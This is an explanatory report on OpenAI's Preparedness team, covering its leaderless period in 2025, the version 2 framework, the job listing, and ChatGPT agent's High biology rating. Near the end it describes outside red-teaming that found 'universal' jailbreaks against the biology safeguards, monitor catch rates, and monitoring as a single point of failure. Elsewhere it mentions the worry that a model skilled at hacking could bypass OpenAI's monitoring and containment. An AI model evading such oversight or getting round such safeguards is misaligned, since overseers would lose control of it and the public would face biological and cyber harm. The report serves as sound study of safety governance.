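| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | Neil Chowdhury, Rachel Dias, Leyton Ho, Kevin Liu, Evan Mays, Tejal Patwardhan |
| MLE-bench | 12 | Neil Chowdhury, Kevin Liu, Leon Maksin, Evan Mays, Tejal Patwardhan |
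| SWE-Lancer | 4 | Samuel Miserendino, Tejal Patwardhan, Michele Wang |
| PaperBench | 13 | Rachel Dias, Leon Maksin, Evan Mays, Tejal Patwardhan |

Patwardhan is the only person who worked on all four papers, which fits the report that she managed much of the team's work. Candela is not an author of any of them.

The team could also call on people outside its core group of about a dozen. Chan Jun Shern, Dane Sherburn, Giulio Starace, James Aung and Oliver Jaffe were among the main authors on every test except SWE-Lancer, but OpenAI lists them separately in the o3-mini card as "Preparedness Collaborators". They may have been contractors or members of another team, though OpenAI described MLE-bench as the Preparedness team's work.

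None of the four tests covers weapons or hacking, perhaps because publishing the questions could help an attacker. Outsiders can therefore examine the team's autonomy work in detail, but for much of its weapons work they have only the system cards' summaries.

### Candela becomes an intern

On 14 April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern. He had moved three weeks earlier to a team working on uses of AI in healthcare. He wrote that he was "back to building" after 11 years without contributing any code. He now described himself on his profile as the "Former Head of Preparedness at OpenAI".

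OpenAI had not announced the change. Obsolete reported it the next day, after asking the company about it. A spokesperson replied that Candela had worked closely on the framework's next version and would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity", and that OpenAI had recently reorganised its safety teams. OpenAI published version 2 of the framework shortly after Obsolete's enquiry. Candela, who had led the team during the revision, had left that role three weeks earlier.

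Obsolete called the departure abrupt, but Candela said he had wanted it for years. He told the audience of *Careers at the Frontier* that he had felt more and more like an impostor since becoming a manager in 2009, because he talked in meetings about things he had never built. As Candela's time at Preparedness was ending, Altman asked whether he would like a bigger role, and Candela asked to be an intern instead.

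He told this story as OpenAI's head of recruiting, at an event meant to attract applicants, so he had good reason to make it sound positive. But nobody has reported a dispute, and companies don't usually let people they force out of a job choose their next one there. If he was already finishing at Preparedness at the end of 2024, as he said, OpenAI may have had up to three months to find a successor before he moved.

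During the three-month internship, Candela wrote tests of how well OpenAI's models answer real questions about health, and he simplified part of the team's code. OpenAI's chief people officer then asked him to become head of recruiting. He thought about it for about a week and started in late June 2025, when his old post as head of Preparedness was still vacant.

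## Who did the work when the team had no head?

Nobody had the title Head of Preparedness between about 24 March 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI divided the job among several people and teams. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judged the test results and the safeguards. Several teams shared the testing and the design of safeguards, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, spoke to the press about both.

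### When the vacancy began

Some news coverage in December 2025 gave a later date for Candela's departure. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* reported that he had announced in July 2025 that he was leaving the team to lead recruiting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* also traced the vacancy to his recruiting job. Both articles leave out his internship, which began three weeks before his LinkedIn post of 14 April. He told an OpenAI audience in July that he was in his fifth week as a recruiter, so he had left Preparedness about three months before he took over recruiting.

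The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI did not announce his exit in March and a new head of recruiting attracts more notice than an intern. But counting from July instead of late March makes it seem that the post had been empty for five months when Altman advertised it, rather than nine.

*OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) makes a different error, naming Mądry as the previous head. Altman may have contributed to the confusion by giving neither of Mądry's successors a title in July 2024. OpenAI's own biography of Candela makes clear that he held the post.

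Candela's LinkedIn profile is also imprecise about when he led the team. Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a recruitment site's copy of the profile, lists him as Head of Preparedness from March 2024 to April 2025. But Mądry was still running the team in March 2024. Candela left his previous employer that month, so the start date is probably when he joined OpenAI. The April end date is close to the date of his LinkedIn post, so he may have rounded it.

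| Head of the team | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 | July 2024 | About 9 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng | 23 July 2024 | 15 November 2024 | Just under 4 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela alone | 15 November 2024 | About 24 March 2025 | Just over 4 months |
| Nobody | About 24 March 2025 | 27 December 2025, when Altman advertised the job | About 9 months |

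When Altman posted, the job had been vacant for about as long as Mądry had held it, and for longer than Candela had. OpenAI had begun looking slightly before that, as one copy of its listing, *Head of Preparedness* (2025), is dated 18 December.

### The reorganisation of spring 2025

In April 2025, after a journalist asked about Candela, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". The spokesperson also said it had spread its preparedness work across several teams that handled capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

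Agarwal had been at OpenAI for five years and had chaired the SAG for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. The chair rotates every year, so if Agarwal served a full term, she chaired the SAG for almost the whole vacancy.

Agarwal took over the SAG around mid-February, about five weeks before Candela left the Preparedness team. According to Stackforce's copy of his profile, Candela had also chaired the SAG, while his team produced OpenAI's system cards and the scorecards in them. He may have been the chair just before Agarwal. If so, he gave up his duties in stages, winding down at the end of 2024, handing over the committee in February and leaving the team in March, which looks more like a planned exit than a sudden one.

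It would also mean that one person had led the team that supplied the evidence and made the final decisions on the committee that judged it. Version 1 of the framework treats the team and the SAG as separate bodies, but has no rule against one person holding both roles. Agarwal's appointment improved matters by splitting the two jobs, because a chair who has not run the tests is freer to question them. But after Candela left, only the job of judging the evidence had a named holder.

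The spokesperson did not say who led the teams that now shared the work, or whether one of them was a smaller Preparedness team. That April, a former employee said safety work at the company had been so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was doing it. The employee was describing earlier conditions, but dividing the work among more teams was unlikely to make it easier to follow.

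In its December listing, *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI sought a "directly responsible leader" to build and coordinate "capability evaluations, threat models, and mitigations", which suggests the earlier arrangement lacked one. (A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about.) OpenAI had divided largely the same areas among separate teams in the spring. The new head would also lead "a small, high-impact team", so either a core of the old team had survived or OpenAI planned to rebuild it.

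### How version 2 reassigned the team's duties

Version 2 of the framework, published on 15 April 2025, does not mention a Preparedness team or a Head of Preparedness. The table compares who has each duty under the two versions.

| Duty | Version 1, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Preparedness team | "Our team", with no further description |
| Write the reports | Preparedness team, every month, for the SAG, leadership and the board | No named author; reports on each model go to the SAG |
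| Recommend what to do | SAG, drawing on the Preparedness team's proposals | SAG |
| Decide | Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee | The same |
| Oversee | Board of directors | The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees leadership; the SAG and "the safety organization leader" oversee how the company carries out the framework |
| Maintain the framework | Preparedness team; any team may propose changes, which the SAG reviews | No named team; the SAG reviews proposed changes |
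| Request an urgent review | Preparedness team | "We" |

The SAG's role grew the most. Under version 1, it assessed cases that the Preparedness team brought to it. Under version 2, it also approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and recommends longer-term investments that future models will need. Leadership kept the same powers, including the right to make decisions without the SAG.

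The only individual safety post in version 2, apart from the SAG's chair, is "the safety organization leader", who works with the SAG to oversee the framework's design and use. This was probably Heidecke, as head of Safety Systems, but OpenAI did not define the post, and the change log uses the plural "safety leaders in the company".

None of the twelve entries in that change log mentions the Preparedness team's removal from the rules, including the last, which is headed "Clarify the governance process". The public announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also omits the team and describes the SAG as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders".

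Losing the monthly report, which the testers used to inform the board directly, mattered more than losing the name. Under version 1, OpenAI also promised to send the board appropriate documents without being asked. Under version 2, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but OpenAI no longer promises a monthly report or unrequested documents, so directors may not know when there is something to ask about.

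OpenAI also dropped the requirement to consult the board when appointing the SAG's members and chair, so leadership alone now appoints the committee that advises it.

One good reason to assign duties to a standing committee is that they can survive a resignation, and OpenAI had lost many of its senior safety staff in the previous year. Candela, who by his own account led the creation of version 2, may have wanted a framework that could run without someone in his job. The drawback is that no particular person is at fault if a test isn't run or a forecast isn't written. OpenAI also argued in the introduction to version 2 that safeguards for stronger models would require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company", but when it published the document, the post best placed to do that coordinating was empty.

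After the vacancy, OpenAI gave at least one of these duties back to the team. Its 2026 job listing, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, includes maintaining the framework in the team's work.

### How a model passes through version 2

ChatGPT agent, for example, went through the process during the vacancy. OpenAI released it in July 2025, and it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological threat.

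**Deciding whether the rules apply.** The framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. It also covers every frontier model planned for release and any AI agent substantially more capable than earlier systems, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A minor update counts if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The SAG settles doubtful cases, but someone first has to notice the gain and alert the committee. A head of Preparedness would have been the obvious person to do so.

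**The Capabilities Report.** Before release, testers run automated tests on the model. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The testers use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and equip it with the best software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The biology tests cover the same five stages of making a weapon as the team's GPT-4 study, and also check whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online. The results go to the SAG with "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them.

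A head would have mattered most at this stage. Raw scores can mislead, as o3-mini's 0% on an engineering test probably did. Whoever compiles the Capabilities Report decides which of these oddities the SAG hears about, and OpenAI did not assign that job to anyone in particular.

At its first review, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The SAG does not have to follow the scores mechanically and can consider how reliable the tests were. Agarwal had all the authority she needed at this stage, so the lack of a team head mattered less, provided the evidence that reached her was good.

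For a model at the High level, OpenAI must then show in a Safeguards Report that its safeguards are adequate. The company lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with protections, and reports how well those protections work and what risk remains. Protections against malicious users include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted customers. Other protections deal with a model that might cause harm on its own.

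Protections like these take time to build, so OpenAI promises to start when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, which requires forecasting the model's abilities. Version 1 gave forecasting to the Preparedness team, and a head could have pressed other departments to act on a forecast. OpenAI managed without a head in June, when it made its forecast about the successors of o3. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company was already increasing its testing and adding precautions. ChatGPT agent came out the following month.

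In its second review, the SAG decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

Leadership makes the final decision, can accept whatever risk remains, and is responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework. A head of the team could have argued to leadership for more staff or time, much as the Preparedness representative had argued for a fallback plan before the launch of GPT-4o. Agarwal could do the same, but she would then be arguing for a plan that her committee had to judge.

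The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Zico Kolter was still leading the committee in November 2025, so this oversight had a known person in charge. A Head of Preparedness would have had no formal role in it, but directors would have had an obvious person to question about the tests.

Any OpenAI employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, and employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches, but version 2 of the framework does not state who investigates them.

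### Who spoke for the work in 2025

Heidecke was the most visible person. In April 2025, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, he defended the company's approach as "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness (repeated in TechBriefly, 2025). In June, he explained the biology forecast to Axios. He said AI could not yet create completely unknown biological threats, and that the nearer concern was its help for people without a background in biology.

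Both publications identified him as head of Safety Systems. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page, *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), on a Singapore government website, lists the same title. It is dated 26 April, eleven days after version 2 came out.

In *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, The Decoder called Heidecke "Chief of Preparedness", which would mean that OpenAI had filled the post as soon as Candela left. This was almost certainly a mistake. Another Decoder article about the same "good balance" remark, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, described him as the person "who leads OpenAI's safety systems", and OpenAI's spokesperson did not mention him as Candela's successor that month.

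Agarwal had more say than Heidecke over individual models, at least on paper, but outsiders knew less about her role. Version 2 did not name the SAG's members or chair. Her position became public because the spokesperson described it to a journalist.

Routine testing could probably continue without a head, because the testers had been a fairly stable group under Candela and most of the people who knew how to do it were still there in the months before he left. Patwardhan, who had reportedly managed much of the testers' work, was the most likely person to keep the tests running day to day, but OpenAI did not name her as head. Natalie Cone, who manages the OpenAI Forum, said at the July event that outside experts from the forum had also worked with Candela's team to build specialised data sets for testing whether models could do harm.

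Heidecke was the executive who came closest to doing the head's job. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that he was leaving after two years as head of Safety Systems, so he held that post throughout the vacancy. But he also had a department to run, and he had a conflict of interest because much of the department's work was building the safeguards that the Preparedness process was supposed to test. Appointing a head would have reduced his workload more than it reduced the conflict, because OpenAI placed the post inside his department.

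## Why did the post stand open, and why was it advertised in December 2025?

OpenAI seems never to have publicly explained why it had no Head of Preparedness for nine months. In comments to a journalist in April 2025, its spokesperson said who had taken over the work but not whether the company planned to appoint a successor. In the December job listing, OpenAI called preparedness "a major priority" without mentioning that the job had been empty since March. SiliconANGLE and Rogelberg covered the listing but reported no explanation from the company.

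OpenAI may have left the post open because it had decided that it didn't need a head, was short of senior safety staff, cared more about its products, or was looking for someone suitable. More than one of these explanations may be true.

### A job OpenAI thought it could do without

If OpenAI had meant to manage without a head of Preparedness, it would have reassigned the head's duties around the time Candela left and not looked for a successor. The events of spring 2025 fit this well. Within weeks of his exit, OpenAI changed the SAG chair, divided the work among several teams and adopted a framework with no role for a head.

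But a company that had lost a manager and had no replacement ready would also share out the work, and it might well call this a reorganisation if a journalist asked. An internal plan from before March 2025 would show whether the new structure caused the vacancy or was a response to it, but no such plan is public.

The December listing is also evidence that the spring arrangement was not meant to be permanent. OpenAI wanted one person to "own OpenAI's preparedness strategy end-to-end", so it had either always seen the arrangement as temporary or changed its mind. Or it may have been undecided about whether the work needs a single leader. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company again divided the work among the leaders of separate risk areas.

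### The loss of senior safety staff

Six people with senior safety jobs left OpenAI or moved to other work there between May and November 2024.

| Person | Safety role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader of Superalignment | Left in May; OpenAI disbanded the team that month |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Left in May |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Moved to reasoning research in July |
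| John Schulman | Leader of alignment work | Left for Anthropic in August |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence | Resigned in October; OpenAI disbanded his team |
| Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | Left in November |

In April 2025, Obsolete reported that only two of the five technical and policy experts who joined the SSC when it began were still in the same or similar jobs: Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Both already had bigger jobs than running the Preparedness team.

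The way some people left might have put off outside candidates. Brundage, who had been at OpenAI for more than six years, wrote that neither it nor any other leading AI company was ready for artificial general intelligence, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Departures continued during the vacancy. Tech Digest reported that Andrea Vallone, whose team worked on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, announced in November 2025 that she was leaving.

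The exits probably left OpenAI without an obvious permanent successor, but a shortage of people doesn't explain why it had no acting head. OpenAI mostly didn't have similar trouble filling other safety jobs. It replaced Mądry within days in July 2024, partly with Candela, who had no known background in weapons or cybersecurity. That autumn it chose Joshua Achiam to lead a new team, Mission Alignment, which The Next Web describes as the successor to Superalignment. In spring 2025 it still had Heidecke, Agarwal and Patwardhan, any of whom could have taken the title for a few months.

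### Competition from products

A company that valued its products more than this post would have filled other management jobs faster and returned to this one only when the vacancy began to cause it problems.

The best evidence that OpenAI had not forgotten the vacancy is Candela's own move to recruiting. By late June 2025, OpenAI had made him head of recruiting, and nobody had replaced him at Preparedness. The person in charge of the company's hiring therefore knew the vacant job better than almost anyone.

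Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* lists the Sora 2 video app, a checkout service inside ChatGPT, new models, developer tools and more capable agents among OpenAI's releases in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reports that internal projects were struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals, and that researchers questioned the future of long-term work at the company. These complaints concern research in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Preparedness.

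The empty post also doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected the work, since the company may have cared about the testing but seen no hurry to appoint someone to run it. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, when it would have been easier to argue that the model fell just short of the threshold.

### Was OpenAI searching all along?

The earliest known copies of OpenAI's listing date from 18 to 20 December. If OpenAI had been looking for a new head since March, the search would probably have left some trace, such as an earlier advertisement or a report that somebody had turned the job down, but none is known.

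By late November, about a month before it advertised the top post, OpenAI was advertising for a Threat Modeling Lead in Safety Systems to take charge of "identifying, modeling, and forecasting frontier risks". This role overlapped with the new head's job, so OpenAI was already trying to strengthen the leadership of this work.

Companies often fill senior jobs by approaching candidates privately, so OpenAI could have been searching without advertising. The job could also have been hard to fill. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, told Business Insider that it was "close to an impossible job", because whoever held it would sometimes have to tell Altman to slow down. Richard Lachman, who teaches digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, thought an experienced technology executive would suit it better than an academic, since academics tend to be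 more cautious. He expected OpenAI to choose someone who was "not quite a 'yes person'" but would be "on brand".

Grossman and Lachman were commenting from outside OpenAI, and the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic within about two months of advertising the post. If a suitable person was available that quickly, a shortage of candidates is a poor explanation for the nine months before. OpenAI might have been trying to recruit Scandinaro for longer, but then it would have had little need to appeal publicly for candidates just after Christmas.

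The most likely explanation is that OpenAI decided in the spring that it could run the work without a head, and then had no pressing reason to reconsider until late in the year. The lack of an obvious successor would have made the decision easier. If the post was a low priority, that would explain why the arrangement lasted after version 2 was finished and Candela had moved on to recruiting. This is all inferred from the order of events, and a single credible report of an earlier search would weaken it considerably.

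### The job in the listing

OpenAI advertised a full-time post in its Safety Systems department in San Francisco, at an estimated base salary of $555,000 a year plus equity. Business Insider described the salary as in line with what people with AI skills could expect to earn, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East called the compensation unusually high. OpenAI gave no figure for the equity, which could be worth more than the salary.

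The new head would lead "the technical strategy and execution" of the Preparedness Framework. The job included:

- building tests of dangerous capabilities that would keep up with a fast schedule of releases
- establishing the threat models behind those tests
- overseeing the design of safeguards, for example against cyberattacks and biological weapons
- guiding how the company interprets test results, and making sure they "directly inform launch decisions"
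- revising the framework as new risks, capabilities or "external expectations" emerge

The post carried a great deal of responsibility but no power to stop a release, and OpenAI promised the new head only influence over how colleagues interpreted the evidence. OpenAI also put one person in charge of both the tests and the safeguards, which would give the new head much the same conflict of interest as Heidecke had. The SAG's separate review reduces that problem, as long as its members hear about any doubts.

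The requirements were broad for such a senior job, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had spent nine months looking for one of a few qualified people. OpenAI wanted someone who had deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, had experience designing rigorous tests and leading technical teams or projects, and was comfortable with "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty". It did not ask for a degree or a minimum number of years of experience, and it listed experience with cybersecurity, biosecurity or deceptive models only as "nice to have".

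The company also asked for someone who could balance "scientific depth with operational realities" and deliver good work on tight deadlines. The Preparedness team had faced the same difficulty with GPT-4o in 2024.

### What Altman told applicants

Altman publicised the job on X on Saturday 27 December, about nine days after the listing first appeared. *OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes him calling it "a critical role at an important time". Altman wrote that models were improving quickly but beginning to present "some real challenges". As examples, he said that the company had seen "a preview" in 2025 of how models could affect mental health, and that models were now good enough at computer security to start finding critical vulnerabilities.

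Rogelberg reported that Altman thought OpenAI already had "a strong foundation of measuring growing capabilities" but now needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse those capabilities, and of how to limit the harm without losing the benefits. If Altman was right, the testers had coped reasonably well without a leader, and the company was weaker on threat models and safeguards. The advertisement for a Threat Modeling Lead fits that view, although Altman, as chief executive, had an incentive to speak well of the existing tests.

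Altman invited applications from people who wanted to help defenders use AI for cybersecurity while denying it to attackers, to deal with the release of biological capabilities, and to make systems that can improve themselves safe to run. These subjects match the three categories version 2 tracks: cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. He warned that the post would be a "stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

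### Models close to the High threshold in cybersecurity

Computer security is the best-supported reason for the timing, because Altman named it and OpenAI had warned about it that month. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) says the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It describes such a model as one that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

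As evidence of the trend, OpenAI cited scores on "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The comparison probably exaggerates the general rate of progress, because only the second model was built specifically for programming. A puzzle with a known solution is also easier than an attack on a real company. Even so, the forecast proved reasonable. By 10 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) described as a high-risk model for cybersecurity.

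Reaching the High level in cybersecurity would give OpenAI more safeguards to coordinate than reaching it in biology had. OpenAI requires protections against theft and misuse in both areas. Before using a High cybersecurity model widely among its own staff, it also requires safeguards against the model itself causing harm, because a model skilled at hacking might bypass the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and contain it.

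The December plan included training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting suspicious use, hiring outside experts to attack the defences, and giving trusted security workers access to stronger tools. OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. Somebody had to coordinate these measures before OpenAI could release a High model, so even a company mainly interested in products would have had good reason to want a head of Preparedness.

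The first known listing appeared eight days after the High forecast, but OpenAI did not explicitly connect the two. The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had forecast High biology models in June and released one in July without advertising for a new head that summer. A second area of High risk may have been more than the divided teams could comfortably handle, but this is a guess.

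### Lawsuits over mental health

Altman himself also cited mental health, after a year of serious complaints about ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that parents in California sued OpenAI for wrongful death after their teenage son killed himself in April 2025, following long conversations with the chatbot. Rogelberg described several such suits, some of which alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions. In November, the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

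OpenAI had already responded in other ways. It acknowledged in August that its safety features could "degrade" in long conversations. It then changed how its models answer people in distress, made it easier to reach crisis hotlines, and set up an eight-person council on users' well-being. In December it announced grants for research on AI and mental health.

Altman did not mention the lawsuits in the passages that Rogelberg and Athrappully quote, so their link to the job is an inference, which Engadget drew by setting the advertisement against the previous year's accusations and suits. The inference is sensible but fits the advertised job poorly. OpenAI named only "cyber, bio" as examples of risk areas in the duties, and it did not mention mental health anywhere in the description of the work.

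Mental health also falls outside version 2 as OpenAI wrote it. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The known cases are tragic but involve far fewer people. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rare effect could in principle reach thousands, so the number of known victims alone doesn't determine whether mental health harms could qualify as severe.

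But OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if it meets four other conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, a way to measure the relevant capability, and an outcome that was not possible without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Psychological harm that builds over months of conversation would be unlikely to meet the last condition, since a company can notice it and change the product. When OpenAI explained why it had dropped persuasion from the framework, it listed emotional well-being among the subjects it would continue to study elsewhere.

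Altman may have wanted the new head to work beyond the framework, or he may have begun with the danger the public knew best. Either way, the lawsuits explain his wording better than they explain OpenAI's decision to fill the post.

### New laws in California and Europe

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, days after Altman's post. Fortune reported that the law requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. OpenAI had previously risked only bad publicity if it broke its own rules, but now it could also be breaking the law. By 10 February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, was accusing OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex.

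The legal definition of a catastrophe is also much broader than OpenAI's. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, while version 2 starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and European rules, counts only harm "arising from a single incident". Separate suicides after separate conversations would therefore probably not qualify even under the 50-death threshold.

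These duties would give a head of Preparedness more to do, and the timing fits well. But OpenAI did not mention the law in the listing. The closest reference was a request that the new head revise the framework as "external expectations" emerge. OpenAI also did not make the head central to compliance afterwards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, put the legal department, not the head, in charge of updates and made a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for obeying the California law. The law may have added to the pressure to fill the job, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

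The case for a European deadline is weaker still. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter is for makers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the code's drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

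The code did widen OpenAI's work. The company had removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks OpenAI must manage and describes the company's approach as still exploratory. OpenAI also promises to review that document at least once a year, and to consider every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. A company preparing for these duties would have wanted a head before the rules took effect in August 2025, or in time for enforcement in August 2026, but neither date explains why the post was advertised in December specifically.

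## Did the framework still bind OpenAI during the vacancy?

OpenAI kept applying the Preparedness Framework while the team had no head. Between July and December 2025, it treated a series of new models as High in biology and credited the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with the main safety judgements. All of those judgements allowed the models to be released. The SAG is not publicly known to have advised against any release that leadership wanted during the vacancy, so nobody outside the company knows whether the framework could have stopped such a release.

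### What an empty post might mean

The vacancy can be read as evidence that OpenAI did not expect the framework to constrain it, since it would otherwise have wanted someone in charge. The company published rules for handling its most dangerous models, then left the team behind those rules without a leader for nine months. On this reading, someone has to keep insisting on safeguards because they cost money and can delay products, and the people who shared the work in 2025 had other jobs to do.

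However, the head of Preparedness had never had the power to decide on a release. The SAG advises leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees it, and both bodies had chairs during the vacancy. On this view, the vacancy was a management gap in one team and is weak evidence about whether the framework still bound OpenAI.

The post could have been empty whether or not the framework still bound OpenAI, so OpenAI's treatment of its models is better evidence. A company that no longer took the framework seriously would have had a strong reason to rate its models below High, since a High rating brings obligations. Where OpenAI fell short of the framework, it also matters whether it had done the same under Mądry or Candela, because the vacancy cannot explain a practice that began earlier.

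### The High rating for ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its test for a High rating, but applied the rating as a precaution.

The test results left room for argument. These were some of the main ones in biology:

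| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | Best of the OpenAI models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | Above 63% but below 80% | 63% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% is the experts' consensus score |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40%, as even GPT-4o was |
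| Advanced biology questions that depend on searching the literature (10 questions) | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 correct |

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. On average, they scored its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, but it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

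SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the literature questions and several other tests. The results on two of its benchmarks were of little use because the product apparently changed during testing and began answering after a single short step of reasoning. OpenAI disclosed this, but someone still had to decide how much those scores should count.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small gains could push a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone. This was a cautious reading of ambiguous results, and it brought some unwelcome publicity. Fortune (2025) introduced ChatGPT agent as a tool that could book travel, build spreadsheets and "just maybe, build a biological weapon". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers.

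OpenAI said the SAG made both decisions that version 2 assigns to it. The SAG first recommended the High rating. After OpenAI compiled an internal report on its safeguards, the SAG found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. OpenAI published a summary of that report but did not name the SAG's members or disclose whether any disagreed.

### What the rating required

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and not to give detailed instructions for research that could be used for both medicine and weapons. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether each response is safe to show. OpenAI also looks for users who keep trying to get dangerous material, and it may ban them or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

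OpenAI set the monitors to catch as much as possible, even if that meant blocking some legitimate users. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but roughly 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Blocking harmless biology content makes a product worse, which suggests that the rating had real consequences. However, OpenAI might have done the same without a framework, to avoid a scandal.

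Outsiders also tested the defences. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven "universal" attacks, which get past the safeguards on many different requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing and warned that the defences relied so heavily on monitoring that monitoring could become a single point of failure.

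OpenAI then tested whether people with no background in the field could get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place. Participants took two one-hour quizzes on how to make dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for one of them. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

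The study was designed to detect a large effect, which OpenAI set at 0.6 standard deviations. The results are fairly good evidence against an effect of that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one, such as the six-point gain on one of the quizzes. The quizzes also tested whether people could answer questions, which is easier than doing the laboratory work.

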